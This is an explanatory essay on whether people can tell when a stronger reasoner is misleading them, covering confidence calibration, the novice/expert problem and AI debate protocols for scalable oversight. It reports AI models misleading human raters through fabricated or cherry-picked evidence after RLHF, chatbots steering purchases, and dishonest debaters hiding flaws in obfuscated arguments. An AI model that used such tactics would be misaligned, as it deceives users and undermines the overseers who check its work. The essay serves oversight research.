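# Can people tell when a stronger agent is out-reasoning them?

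## What it means to notice being out-reasoned, and how it is measured

People often argue with, bargain with or take advice from a stronger agent, meaning a person or AI system that reasons better than they do or knows more about the subject. They can come away with a false belief or a bad deal, and may not notice. Psychologists have long studied one part of this problem, which is how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy. The problem has recently become a practical one for AI developers too, because they rely on people to judge the work of systems that increasingly outperform the people judging them.

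*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) includes a transcript that shows what an unnoticed loss can look like. People at New York University, most of them from its debate team, argued over questions about science fiction stories. Two debaters had read the story, and each defended one of two answers. The judge had not read it and saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified as verbatim.

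One question asked about the title of a story, "Jupiter's Joke". In the right answer, a court sends the hero to face a race of scorpion-like creatures who turn out to be less dangerous than people thought. In the wrong answer, the creatures are tricking him and plan to hold him for ransom. The judge started at 50-50. The debater with the wrong answer soon admitted that no passage directly showed a ransom plot. But the debater with the right answer had misread the story and said some stolen emeralds were on Jupiter, and the opponent quoted the line that placed them on Mars. The judge took this for the debater's second lie and ended the debate 90% sure of the wrong answer.

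### Bad arguments, lies and good reasons

The quotations that turned the judge against the right answer were real. The judge was misled mostly by selection and emphasis, and took a true point about emeralds, which had little to do with the title, as a sign of how trustworthy one side was. A person is out-reasoned, roughly, when the other side's skill in choosing, ordering and framing its points leads them to a worse belief or choice than a fair view of the same material would have.

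Lying is different from out-reasoning someone, though the two often occur together. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people how AI models had persuaded them to accept wrong answers, and found both. Some arguments relied on fabricated evidence, while others cherry-picked real evidence or hid a subtle mistake about cause and effect. The difference matters because the two require different defences. Anyone with the source text can catch an invented quotation, but checking that a quotation is genuine won't reveal that it was chosen selectively and that the next paragraph undercuts it.

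Catching a lie doesn't settle who is right, either. In another of the New York debates, about a story called "Stalemate in Space", the debater defending the right answer lied about the plot. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge finished 99% sure of the wrong answer.

If a stronger agent persuades someone with good reasons, that person has lost nothing, so a change of mind is not in itself evidence of harm. To count losses, a researcher needs an independent standard for what the person should have concluded. The story questions have an answer key, and bargains have prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' belongings for them, and the same broken bicycle sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. Questions about tax policy or capital punishment usually have no such standard, so an experiment can show that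 opinions changed without showing that they changed for the worse.

### Three things a person might notice

*Awareness of the gap* is knowing that the other side is the stronger reasoner. *Awareness of influence* is knowing that the exchange shifted one's belief or choice, and in which direction. *Awareness of error* is being less confident in one's wrong judgments than in one's correct ones.

The judge of "Jupiter's Joke" more or less had the first two. The judge knew that both debaters had read the story, and typed in new odds after every round, so the move from 50% to 90% was visible on the screen. The judge still had little doubt about the final verdict.

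A judge can know about the gap and still not know how much to trust the expert. Michael and colleagues also ran sessions in which a judge talked to a single expert, who might be defending either the right or the wrong answer. Two judges voiced nearly the same suspicion, that the expert could be leaving out key evidence. One still accepted the expert's answer with 98% confidence and was right. The other questioned the expert at length about a spy story called "The Cool War", accepted the answer with only 60% confidence, and was wrong. Two transcripts can't establish how often suspicion helps, but they do show that judges with the same awareness of the gap can be nearly certain or have real doubt.

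The other combinations are easy to find in ordinary life. A shopper can feel a salesman's push and still think the salesman is a fool, so he notices the influence but not the gap in ability. A patient can know that her doctor knows more than she does, change her mind during the appointment, and later believe she had thought so all along. And a person can doubt an answer because the question is hard, without suspecting that a skilled opponent was involved.

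Awareness of error is the most useful of the three because only it shows a person which judgments need another look. Awareness of the gap gives a person a reason to distrust everything the stronger agent says, including the many things it gets right. Awareness of influence has the same weakness, since good reasons influence people too.

### Asking people, and checking their memories

The direct way to measure whether people notice being influenced is to ask them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let people pick an e-book with a chatbot's help. The researchers marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, and in some conditions told the chatbot to push those titles. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and asked those who said yes to name the products. Each participant's score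 was the share of the products they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias got zero.

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, about one choice in five should fall on a sponsored book without any steering. A much higher rate shows that the chatbot influenced buyers as a group. But we can't tell which buyers would have picked the same book anyway, so we can't check any one person's claim that "it didn't affect me".

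The wording of the question also matters. Some participants were warned in advance and saw "Sponsored" labels throughout, yet their average score was only about 35%. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many of them didn't think of a labelled promotion as bias. If so, part of the apparent failure to notice bias is a disagreement about what "bias" means. Knowing about an attempt at influence is also different from knowing that it worked. More than half of the people who received the warning chose a sponsored book.

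A less direct method compares recalled beliefs with recorded ones. The researcher records a person's opinion, presents an argument, records the opinion again, and then asks what the person originally thought. Someone who moved from 30 to 60 on a scale but remembers starting at 55 has missed most of the change. Ordinary forgetting can look the same as unnoticed influence, so the study also needs a comparison group that hears no argument and tries to recall its old answers after the same delay.

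### Confidence against accuracy

To measure awareness of error, which neither method does, researchers collect many judgments on questions with known answers and ask for a confidence rating on each. A single judgment isn't enough, because a judge who reports 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten, and "Jupiter's Joke" may have been one of those times.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To compute the expected calibration error, a researcher sorts judgments into bins by confidence (50–60%, 60–70% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better on both measures.

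Suppose three judges each answer 100 questions with two possible answers, and each gets 60 right. The cautious judge reports 60% confidence in every answer. The overconfident judge reports 90% every time. The discerning judge reports 100% on 20 questions and gets them all right, then reports 50% on the other 80 and gets half of them right.

| Judge | Correct | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Average confidence when right, minus when wrong |
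|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 of 100 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 60 of 100 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Discerning | 60 of 100 | 0.20 | 0 | 17 points |

The cautious judge and the discerning judge both have zero calibration error, but only the discerning judge has any idea which 40 answers are wrong. The last column measures this awareness, and *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls the measure "discrimination".

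Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how the Brier score mixes these things together. It breaks into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O depends only on the share of answers that are right; at 60% it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three judges. C, the calibration penalty, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. It is zero for the cautious and discerning judges, and 0.3² = 0.09 for the overconfident one. R, the resolution, is the average squared gap between accuracy at each confidence level and the judge's overall accuracy. It is zero for a judge who always gives the same confidence. For the discerning judge it is 0.2 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.04, which lowers the score from 0.24 to 0.20.

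Someone who is poorly calibrated can still be excellent at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In an example from Fleming and Lau, a woman answers 60% of questions correctly, and always reports 90% confidence when she is right and 80% when she is wrong. Her calibration error is 0.38, worse than the overconfident judge's. Yet her ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones. If the questions have two options, anyone who noticed the pattern could correct all her mistakes by reversing the answers she rated at 80%.

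A stronger agent that lowers a judge's accuracy will tend to lower the judge's awareness of error too, even if the judge's self-knowledge is as good as ever. This is because someone answering at chance gets half the questions right by luck, and introspection can't distinguish the lucky answers from the unlucky ones. To separate self-knowledge from accuracy, Fleming and Lau recommend a measure called meta-*d′*, which is how good a perfectly self-aware judge would have to be at the task to produce the observed confidence ratings. It is then divided by how good the real judge is. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the judge's decisions was lost by the time the judge rated them. *Contested science*, a study of how people interpret scientific evidence, uses meta-*d′* because two people can read the evidence equally well and still differ in how well they know when they have misread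 it.

Asking people once how good they are at spotting bad arguments can't replace these measures. Someone who rates herself too highly may be unable to see her errors, or may just be reluctant to give herself a low mark, and a single rating doesn't show which.

How people are paid also affects the confidence they report. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the logarithm (base 2) of the probability they had put on the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Judges do best on average under this rule when they report the probabilities they actually believe. Before the penalty, staying at 50% scores −1, and the judge of "Jupiter's Joke", who had left 10% on the right answer, scored about −3.3. Wen and colleagues deliberately paid people in a way that discouraged staying at 50%, and they warn against reading the resulting confidence figures as true probabilities.

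Two further measures look at what people do. The first is whether people decline to answer questions they would have got wrong, which counts as a sign of awareness. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) use this measure in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, where people could decline any question. The second measure suits people who check somebody else's answers. It is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts as right. Overall accuracy can conceal a high false positive rate. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a checker who approves everything is 60% accurate and has a false positive rate of 100%. A checker who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero but is useless, so the rate means little without the share of *right* answers that the checker accepts.

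### Why human supervision of AI depends on this

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully evaluate. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) set out a way to test such methods now, called sandwiching. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model that outperforms them on the subject but whose answers experts can still check.

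The most familiar form of human supervision is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. This rewards outputs that look right to the raters, so when raters can't tell right from wrong, it can teach the model to be convincing instead of correct. The raters' false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs they judge to be right, measures how much opportunity the model has to learn this.

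Debate is a proposed remedy in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, on the theory that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. It is usually compared with consultancy, the single-expert procedure behind the "Cool War" transcript. The expert in consultancy argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, which Michael and colleagues intended as a worst-case version of RLHF. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists debate among the main approaches to scalable oversight but cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new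 code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that human approval without comprehension is meaningless.

A supervisor doesn't need to be right every time if the doubtful cases go to someone who can check them more carefully. Suppose an expert has time to recheck 80 of each judge's 100 answers. The discerning judge sends the 80 marked 50%, and no errors remain. The cautious judge has no basis for choosing and sends 80 at random, which leaves about 8 errors among the other 20. The overconfident judge, who marks every answer 90%, may see no reason to send any, and then all 40 errors remain. The discerning judge's result depends on the 20 answers marked certain all being correct. If a stronger agent can make the judge certain of even a few wrong answers, the expert will never recheck them.

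## Theory: whether a weaker reasoner can recognise or check a stronger one

A judge who can't follow an argument might still work out which arguer to trust. Philosophers have studied how, and their conclusions are fairly pessimistic. Computer scientists have asked whether the judge could check the claim without matching the arguer's skill. They have proved that, under certain conditions, a weak checker can tell whether a much stronger arguer's claim is true. Most of the disagreement is about whether real questions and real judges meet those conditions.

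### A novice facing two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between two experts who contradict each other. His novice has no opinions on the subject, or none he would rely on, and no time to become an expert. Socrates raises a similar question in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, describes two broad approaches, which are to assess the issue oneself or to assess the people testifying. Assessing the issue is extremely unpromising, because training gives the experts a large edge. Goldman therefore examined five kinds of evidence a novice could have about the experts: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree, their credentials, their biases and their track records.

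A novice comparing two experts has trouble judging their arguments, because they rest mostly on premises whose truth he can't establish. He is also badly placed to tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion. But he can observe how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every point and the other never manages to, the novice can reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman considers this real but inconclusive evidence, and warns that quick, polished replies may come from a skilled debater or a well-coached witness.

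The judge in "Jupiter's Joke" reasoned in roughly this way about the emeralds and reached the wrong verdict. The inference works only when superior knowledge best explains why an agent won the exchange, and a stronger agent may win simply because it argues better.

Counting how many experts agree has a different weakness. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of the true claims he considers and 20% of the false ones. His endorsement is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so a novice who started at 50% should move to 80%. If another expert reaches the same view independently, the odds go up by a factor of four again, and the novice should be about 94% sure. But a disciple who repeats whatever his teacher believes would have agreed either way, so his agreement adds nothing. In Goldman's analysis, once expert X has endorsed a claim, the agreement of expert Y counts as further evidence only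 if

P(Y endorses it | X endorses it, and it is true) > P(Y endorses it | X endorses it, and it is false).

A novice often can't tell whether people who agree reached their views independently. Goldman's examples of agreement without independence are a guru with slavish followers and a rumour that many people repeat. Agreement among ten copies of one AI model would have the same flaw. Credentials have this problem too, because a degree largely shows that established experts approved of the candidate's methods and basic beliefs.

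Evidence of bias is easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. Such evidence helps a novice when only one of the experts has something to gain. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when all the experts may have interests that differ from the novice's, or when the novice doesn't know which of them do. He suspects that this is the usual situation.

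Goldman is most hopeful about track records. Ordinary people in 2000 couldn't say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If an astronomer gets many such predictions right, novices can tell that the astronomer has knowledge they lack. They can also tell whether a mechanic's repairs work. However, a juror can't go and collect the track records of two opposing witnesses. A track record is also weak evidence about a strategic agent, which could be honest whenever the answer will eventually come out and mislead people when it won't.

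Goldman calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". That seems fair for the problem he set himself, picking the better expert. Apart from the arguments, though, all of his evidence is about the expert rather than the particular claim. It can make a novice aware of the gap if he has enough skill to recognise skill in others, which some psychologists doubt, but it can't show him which of the better expert's statements are wrong.

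### Declining to be argued with

A novice who can't evaluate arguments might do better to ignore them. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, and so on for several more rounds.

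Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks. Several had theories about the real event behind the story of Noah's Flood, such as the fall of Atlantis or a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be true. This was a good test because it required no knowledge of ancient history. If four incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least three of them are false, so the reader's conviction is a poor guide in that field. Alexander decided to believe the professors of archaeology and not to change his mind in response to any argument against them, even one he can't answer.

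Alexander's justification is Bayesian. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, hearing a convincing argument is no evidence, and listeners should keep their original belief. He does this only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks most people are right to do it more widely, since otherwise any politician or smooth-talking businessman could argue them into anything.

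The policy protects a person's existing beliefs whether or not they are true. Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird, and people there will resist it in the same way. He also concedes that only people who never learn the policy can discover that something basic is wrong and get everyone else to consider it. The policy creates a more immediate problem for someone supervising an AI system. If none of the system's arguments can change her mind, she learns nothing from a system that knows more than she does, and her judgments do not improve.

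### The prosecutor and the judge

Alexander's justification covers an arguer who would be equally convincing if he were wrong. Many arguers slant the evidence but find it somewhat easier to make a case for the truth. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how a rational listener should respond to such arguers.

In their example a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so with no further evidence he acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. The prosecutor must report the results of his investigation truthfully, but he can choose what kind of investigation to run.

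Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. He convicts 60 people, although he knows that only 30 are guilty. He is right about the 30 guilty people and the 40 he acquits, so he is still right 70% of the time.

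The prosecutor has got what he wanted without fooling the judge, who knows that half of his convictions are mistaken and all of his acquittals are correct. The judge's awareness of error has even improved. He used to be 70% confident in every verdict, and now he is certain of 40 verdicts and 50% confident in the other 60, which lowers his Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15. More generally, evidence can't make a rational listener worse off on average if he knows how the other side selected it, because he can always ignore it.

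That protection disappears if the judge is wrong about the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose the judge believes the investigation incriminates all of the guilty but only 10% of the innocent. He would expect 37 incriminating reports per 100 defendants, 30 of them about guilty defendants, so he would take each report to mean an 81% chance of guilt. A prosecutor who realises this can run an investigation that incriminates everybody.

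| Situation | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Judge's confidence when convicting | Share of convictions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 | – | – |
| Judge knows the prosecutor's strategy | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Judge is wrong about the strategy | 100 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 81% | 30% |

After enough cases, the misinformed judge might notice that every report is incriminating, when he expected only about a third to be. Someone who hears a single case can't notice this pattern. If the judge knew that the prosecutor incriminates everybody, he would keep his estimate of guilt at 30% and acquit, which is Alexander's policy.

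People who face a stronger reasoner seldom know its strategy this precisely. To weigh the quotation about the emeralds properly, the judge of "Jupiter's Joke" would have needed to know how often a debater defending the wrong answer can find something equally damaging. A judge with little experience of skilled debaters will probably underestimate this.

### Checks that work against any strategy

Some checks don't require any knowledge of the arguer's strategy. The simplest are for answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm a finished one in a minute, however clever or dishonest the solver was. In the 1980s computer scientists developed interactive proofs, which extend this idea to claims that have no easily checked solution by letting the checker ask questions that the arguer can't predict.

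Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can answer correctly every time. If they are the same colour, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So if she gets 20 right in a row, he can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

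Theorists want such a procedure to have two properties. *Completeness* means an honest arguer with a true claim can convince the checker. *Soundness* means no arguer, however able, can convince the checker of a false claim except by rare luck. The prosecutor's judge had no guarantee of soundness, so he had to rely on what he knew about the person arguing.

Machine-checked mathematics offers soundness for very long arguments. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes each step in a form that a program can test against fixed rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, people can trust it without following the argument. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof, with a Lean version, of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as it reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

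Someone who uses a proof checker such as Lean still has to read the formal statement of the theorem and make sure it means what she thinks it means, because the program only tests whether the steps lead to that statement. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. But most questions have no agreed formal statement. For example, nobody can write "this is the better candidate for the job" in Lean in a way that settles which candidate is better.

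### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) tried to get something like soundness for questions in ordinary language. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a person decides who won. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge doesn't have to notice an attempt to mislead, as long as the opponent notices it and can explain it in terms the judge understands.

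"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations. But if both agents are good enough, each picks its best available reply at every turn, so the one line of argument the judge sees is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

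A mathematical example shows how much work this can save. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2^100, a 31-digit number, and nobody could check so many candidates one by one. She must also state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and Bob points to one that is wrong. They divide that half in the same way, and after 100 divisions they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime and do some addition and subtraction along the way.

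Irving and colleagues put the general result in the language of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer only questions in the class P. If one agent may offer a supporting answer x for H to check, the procedure can handle the class NP, which covers puzzles like sudoku. Now let an opponent reply with y. Alice wins on question q if

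there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

In other words, she has an opening statement that Bob cannot rebut. Longer debates keep alternating "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

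The result means that a judge who can only do easy calculations can get correct answers to problems thought to be far harder than NP. Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy because it assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. For real debates, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

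"AI safety via debate" reports one small test, with a weak image classifier as the judge. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when the players chose them. In those games the lying player had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its digit during the game, accuracy was only 74.4%.

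Irving and colleagues described several ways debate could fail. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that its opponent can't refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model. A judge may cling to a belief that both debaters know is false. A judge might also be able to check any three statements in a row but lose track of a debate with a hundred. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes recent theoretical work that supports some of these worries. In that work, Voudouris and colleagues showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested diverse juries as a possible remedy.

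A debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. This rule lets a short debate stand in for a huge number of possible arguments. It is safe with perfect players, because the honest one never says anything false, but it is risky if the honest debater can make mistakes. In "Jupiter's Joke", the honest debater did say something false, and a judge applying this rule would have had good grounds for the wrong verdict.

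### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more basic problem, which they found by having people debate physics questions. They had already changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, to deal with ambiguity, they let debaters cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent that didn't know how the debate had gone since. (With human debaters, a teammate stood in for the copy.) Even so, the debater with the wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

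Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can split the argument into two parts by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one part is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can split that part again.

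Something similar works for ordinary claims. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. He then argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false: the conditional if A is true, and A itself otherwise. With a little more care, he can split each statement again without creating further errors. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 small steps, only one of them false, and debaters who are sure that F is false may not know which step it is. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

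Judges could learn to distrust such arguments if honest arguments looked different. Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater might be able to explain what is suspicious about the RSA argument, so they don't expect that case to cause trouble. For the physics questions, they found no reliable difference. Two honest arguments they drew up had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any of many steps could have undermined the conclusion. A dishonest critic could therefore claim that an honest argument contains a mistake he can't locate, just as an honest critic does with a dishonest argument.

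This undoes much of the PSPACE result, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what that debater has the resources to verify. In the analogy, the limit drops from PSPACE to the class MA, which roughly covers claims whose complete proof the debater could write out for someone to check. A lot of expert knowledge can't be written out this way. A physicist may be right to be 90% sure of an answer because she has seen many similar problems, yet be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can verify.

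It is less clear how often the problem would arise in practice. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they were unsure how much these arguments helped the dishonest side in free-form debates, where it already had easier tactics such as changing the subject.

### Making the prover find the mistake

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent who does exponentially more. However, the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. For a large change to a computer program, this means documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

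To keep debates short, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. A *prover* breaks a claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* says how likely each one is to be true. The prover picks one subclaim, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. The estimator then assigns probabilities to the new subclaims. The prover scores points if these probabilities imply that the old estimate was off in the direction the prover predicted. At the last level, a human makes the judgment instead of the estimator.

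Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can consistently say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. To score well, the prover has to find a subclaim for which 90% is badly off. The one it picks will probably be true, so the estimate will be off by only 10 points. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the estimate there will be off by about one point. In the original debate game, the honest critic lost if it couldn't find the flaw. Here the estimator only has to be honest about its uncertainty, and the prover loses if it can't find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities.

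Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that can keep the prover's average score low and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the probability that such errors change the conclusion is at most ρ × ε.

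In the paper's example, the claim is that a majority of studies on a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the claim is stable with ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, it could be certain that one of them is wrong. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper, which defined stability differently, contained an error that three of the authors later found and fixed.

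The other conditions are also demanding. The prover must be able to answer all of its own subclaims correctly, and it can use only a few at each step. The proven limit on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, though a better proof might reduce it. Using few subclaims makes stability harder to achieve, because the natural way to make an argument stable is to rest it on many independent pieces of evidence.

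The guarantee also holds only on average. A prover trained this way should learn to answer almost all questions correctly, because correct answers receive more reward over many debates. But the side with the wrong answer can still win a particular debate, so a person who watched only one couldn't rely on its outcome.

In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover whose only good argument is unstable will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since their protocol can't tell true from false when the argument is unstable. This is a real drawback, because a cautious judge could already avoid being fooled by obfuscated arguments if it rejected everything long and delicate. The hard part was finding a way to accept the honest arguments, and the protocol does this only for stable ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs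 for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and use the protocol for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. We don't yet know whether most important questions fall into one of these groups.

The prover-estimator theorem also assumes that the human answers the last and smallest question correctly. Irving and colleagues gave an example of such a question. Two AI systems debating a proof thousands of pages long have narrowed their disagreement to a single inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". The judge has never heard of either, but only has to decide whether one sentence follows from three others. Irving and colleagues thought a person with basic mathematical knowledge could do this. They also expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on it, and said only experiments could settle whether people are good enough judges.

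## Studies of whether people recognise skill greater than their own

Debate needs a human judge who can tell a sound step from an unsound one, and Goldman's novice needs to tell which expert knows more. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of both abilities by giving people a test and then asking how well they and others did. People are often poor at this when checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, but they seem to do better when shown an answer they can check for themselves.

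### The double burden

The best-known experiments are in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). In four studies, Cornell undergraduates took a test and estimated how they compared with their peers. In one test, they rated 30 jokes, and their score was based on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The other tests covered logic, grammar and a type of card puzzle. The table shows the students who scored in the bottom quarter.

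| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile of bottom quarter | Percentile they estimated | Questions they got right | Questions they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging jokes | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

Kruger and Dunning attribute these results to a "dual burden". People who lack the knowledge to answer correctly also lack the knowledge to see that their answer is wrong, or that someone else's is right.

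In one card puzzle, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. To test the rule, you must turn over A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. A and 7 is a tempting wrong answer, but nothing behind the 7 could break the rule. Someone who chooses A and 7 will think he is right and that a classmate who chose A and 4 is wrong.

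Kruger and Dunning accept that people sometimes know their limits, and doubt that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan at basketball. The double burden applies where knowing the subject and being good at it are nearly the same thing, as in grammar or logic. In sport, a person can understand what good play looks like and know that he can't do it.

People also need to know a little about a subject before they can overrate themselves. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, points out that hardly anyone would volunteer to perform a friend's heart bypass, but many football fans think they could manage their team better than its manager. The fans have picked up enough fragments over the years to form a plausible opinion. An adviser who explains things clearly might similarly give a listener enough knowledge to feel competent but not enough to spot a mistake.

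### What the statistical critique leaves standing

In Social Science Space's *Unskilled But Aware* (2023), the mathematics lecturer Eric Gaze argues that Kruger and Dunning's method of analysis produced much of this pattern. He and his colleagues invented 1,154 people and gave each a random test score and a random self-rating. The bottom quarter scored at about the 12.5th percentile on average but rated itself at about the 50th, an overestimate of 37.5 points that involved no human psychology.

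This is regression to the mean. When two measurements are only loosely related, people with extreme scores on one tend to score closer to average on the other. People in the bottom quarter in the logic study overestimated themselves by about 50 points, which is more than random numbers produce. Gaze attributes the excess to most people's belief that they are better than average.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They argued that if regression fully explained the results, the best students would have misjudged themselves as much as the worst, but the best students' errors were smaller. However, regression combined with general optimism fits the logic results quite well. If every student had guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would have overestimated themselves by 53 percentile points and the top quarter would have underestimated themselves by 21. The actual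 errors were 50 and 18 points.

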